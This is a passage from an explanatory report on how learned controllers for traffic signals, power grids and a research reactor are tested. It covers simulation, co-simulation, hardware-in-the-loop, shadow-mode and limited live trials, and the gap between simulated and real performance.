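| How vehicles move | Light and heavy loads, rain, snow | Several methods about equally, none reliably |
| What counts as success | More weight on efficiency, emissions, fairness or safety | Estimating the real goal from results |

Every change made the controllers perform worse, and delay had the largest effect. The controllers made a decision every ten seconds, so a 60-second delay left six decisions waiting to take effect. A controller that detects a long queue requests a green light, then detects the same queue ten seconds later and requests another green light, although the first request may already be enough.

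Delay was also among the easiest problems to correct. Two methods that predict future traffic removed most of the gap, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the real delay was up to 60. Training with the delay but without a prediction helped much less. A tester therefore cannot assume that a controller trained with some delay will cope with slow equipment.

In some tests with failed detectors, even the best countermeasure made drivers' trips longer than using none. This matters in practice because detectors fail often. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% reported no data and the others missed 29% of their measurements on average.

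These results are better for comparing causes than for predicting delays on a real street. Each value comes from a single training run, and for most of the tests Al Rafi and colleagues averaged the five best versions of the controller, which understates the gap. They also left out pedestrians and tested each change separately, except for combining several sensor faults. A controller that fails in the second simulator is clearly fragile, but success there is weaker evidence of robustness because CityFlow and SUMO share assumptions, such as attentive drivers.

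### Connecting several simulators

A power grid depends on communications and control software as well as its lines and generators. *Co-simulation* connects separate simulators of these parts and lets them exchange data as they run. It can reveal failures that a grid simulator alone would miss, such as a correct command that arrives too late.

Two widely used tools for this are HELICS and mosaik. They mainly keep the programs' clocks consistent, since one program may advance in one-second steps while another jumps from message to message. In HELICS, each program requests the next time it wants to move to, and HELICS grants the request once no other program can still send that program an earlier message. In mosaik, each program reports when it next needs to run, and a central scheduler starts it once the programs it depends on have reached that time.

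If a controller sends a command at 14:00:00.2 and the communications network takes 0.4 seconds to deliver it, a grid program with one-second steps applies the command at 14:00:01. If the programs exchanged data only every five seconds, the command would take effect at 14:00:05, and the tester might blame the controller for a delay that the test set-up caused. Two programs' calculations may also depend on each other's results for the same instant, as when voltage and load depend on each other. The programs then have to repeat the calculation until the values agree, or one must use a slightly old value.

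A simpler solution is to run everything in real time. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks*, connected a real-time simulator of a 39-point grid to an emulated communications network. In several scenarios, emergency load shedding kept the grid stable when messages arrived promptly. With enough delay or message loss, the shedding came too late, a failure that would not have appeared in a simulator that delivered every command instantly.

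### Adding real equipment

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, real control equipment operates a simulated network, so the simulator has to run in real time. If each step represents 50 microseconds, the simulator must finish calculating each step in less than 50 microseconds, or the equipment will receive signals late.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the real device, whereas co-simulation uses a model based on the device's documentation. It can therefore reveal faulty firmware, a wrong setting, a driver that rounds values or a processor that is sometimes too slow. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes such tests as good evidence about real code, devices and timing, but not about behaviour in the field, because the environment is still simulated.

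The controller in a roadside traffic signal cabinet may reject a phase change that the simulator allowed. Al Rafi and colleagues imitated these rejections in software. They also cite a May 2026 set-up by Zhang, Zachár and others that uses commercial signal controllers. Testing on those controllers would reveal rules that the software version left out.

Work at the Purdue reactor shows the kinds of problems that real equipment can add. Theos and colleagues' ultrasonic sensor for one of the rods gave noisy readings and occasional false ones when sound reflected off nearby objects, so they had to filter the data and move the sensor. They also had a timing problem. The twin has one second to complete each update, and encrypted communication took 390 milliseconds of it. The program that draws the neutrons in three dimensions had met the one-second limit without encryption, but it sometimes needed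 more than the remaining 610 milliseconds. The neutron calculation was fast enough, so only the display was late.

### Running alongside operators without acting

In *shadow mode*, the controller receives live data and records what it would do while operators run the network as usual. This can reveal errors that a hardware test, whose inputs are still artificial, misses. The live data may include a renamed line, a sensor that has been broken for months, or a combination of maintenance and weather that no scenario contained.

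Theos and colleagues similarly ran their twin to provide information to the reactor's operators. In one test, the reactor's power twice rose from zero to 10% and then 65% of its maximum before returning to zero. The twin's estimate of the power differed from the measured value by 9.2% on average. The researchers attribute most of the difference to possibly inaccurate data on how strongly each rod affects the reactor, and to errors that passed from one part of the twin to another. They conclude that validating a model on stored data is not enough, because conditions can move outside the range of those data.

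An average error of 9.2% may be acceptable when forecasts are used to advise operators, since new measurements arrive every second. The error would matter more if it were largest during fast changes of power, when operators most need a forecast. Theos and colleagues report that their forecasts are more sensitive to errors at those times.

The main limitation of shadow mode is that the controller's actions never affect the network. Testers can check its forecasts only when operators do what it would have done. Operators and the controller probably agree most often in easy situations, so these forecasts may be more accurate than those for difficult situations. When the two disagree, testers can simulate the controller's choice, but they are then uncertain again about whether the simulator matches the real network.

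The results of a shadow test also depend on which disturbances occur during it. After the 1996 outage, Bonneville developed a wide-area control system and demonstrated it on live measurements. The sudden loss of 4,600 MW of generation near Phoenix in June 2004 gave Bonneville's engineers a rare chance to check the system's response to a major disturbance. Most shadow tests will not include such an event. If a controller makes no serious mistake in 52 weeks, by the rule of three it could still make one in up to 6% of similar weeks.

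### Letting the controller act

A limited trial is the first step that measures how the real network responds to the controller, including how people change their behaviour. Testers restrict what the controller may do and keep a fallback ready. For example, a learned signal controller might be allowed to change each green light by at most five seconds from the city's normal plan, with the fallback taking over if a queue reaches the previous junction. The fallback has to take over early enough to clear that queue, so testers need to trigger it deliberately during the trial to check that it does. Because the limits are tight, testers learn little about what the controller would do with full authority.

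Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes such a trial at Purdue University's reactor in Indiana. Computers in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod, and the link between the two sites included a cloud service in Virginia. The rod made small corrections to keep the power steady, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems could override the commands throughout. According to Purdue's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), the reactor's output would power about ten microwave ovens.

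In the trial, the team first controlled the rod with an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model that ran within a physics simulation. The trial is good evidence that the remote connection worked and that a learned model could take part in small adjustments, but weak evidence that learning improved the control. The laboratory does not compare the two stages or report a simulated prediction of how steady the power would be. The twin's 9.2% error comes from a different test, in which operators controlled the reactor.

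Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. By this rule, the trial supports claims about small corrections at steady power, but not about starting the reactor or handling a fault. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, has presented a separate semi-autonomous design in which rules would limit the possible actions, a learned model would forecast their effects, and a scoring system would reject the unsafe ones and choose among the rest.

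On power grids, the closest equivalent is an assistant whose advice operators may follow, such as TenneT's GridOptions. The evaluation described earlier did not compare the tool's predicted line flows with the actual flows that followed. TenneT could make this comparison by storing each forecast and checking it after operators act on the advice, without giving the tool more authority.

AI-timed traffic signals have had more freedom to act. In a 2012 trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, Surtrac, which plans green times from detector readings, reduced average travel times by about a quarter. Surtrac is a planning program, so its success is little evidence of how well learned policies would work. The trial also compared travel times before and after the change, which measures the benefit but does not test a simulator's prediction.

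Al Rafi and colleagues find that practical projects using learned signal controllers typically combine several remedies at one site, such as real demand data, corrections for faulty detectors and legal signal plans. Developers test these remedies together, so it is hard to tell which one reduced the sim-to-real gap. A city could learn more by publishing a simulated forecast of travel times, longest waits and conflicts before the trial, then alternating the new and old controllers weekly. The difference between the forecast and the measurements would be the sim-to-real gap for that site, although a few months of ordinary traffic would include too few crashes to check a crash forecast.
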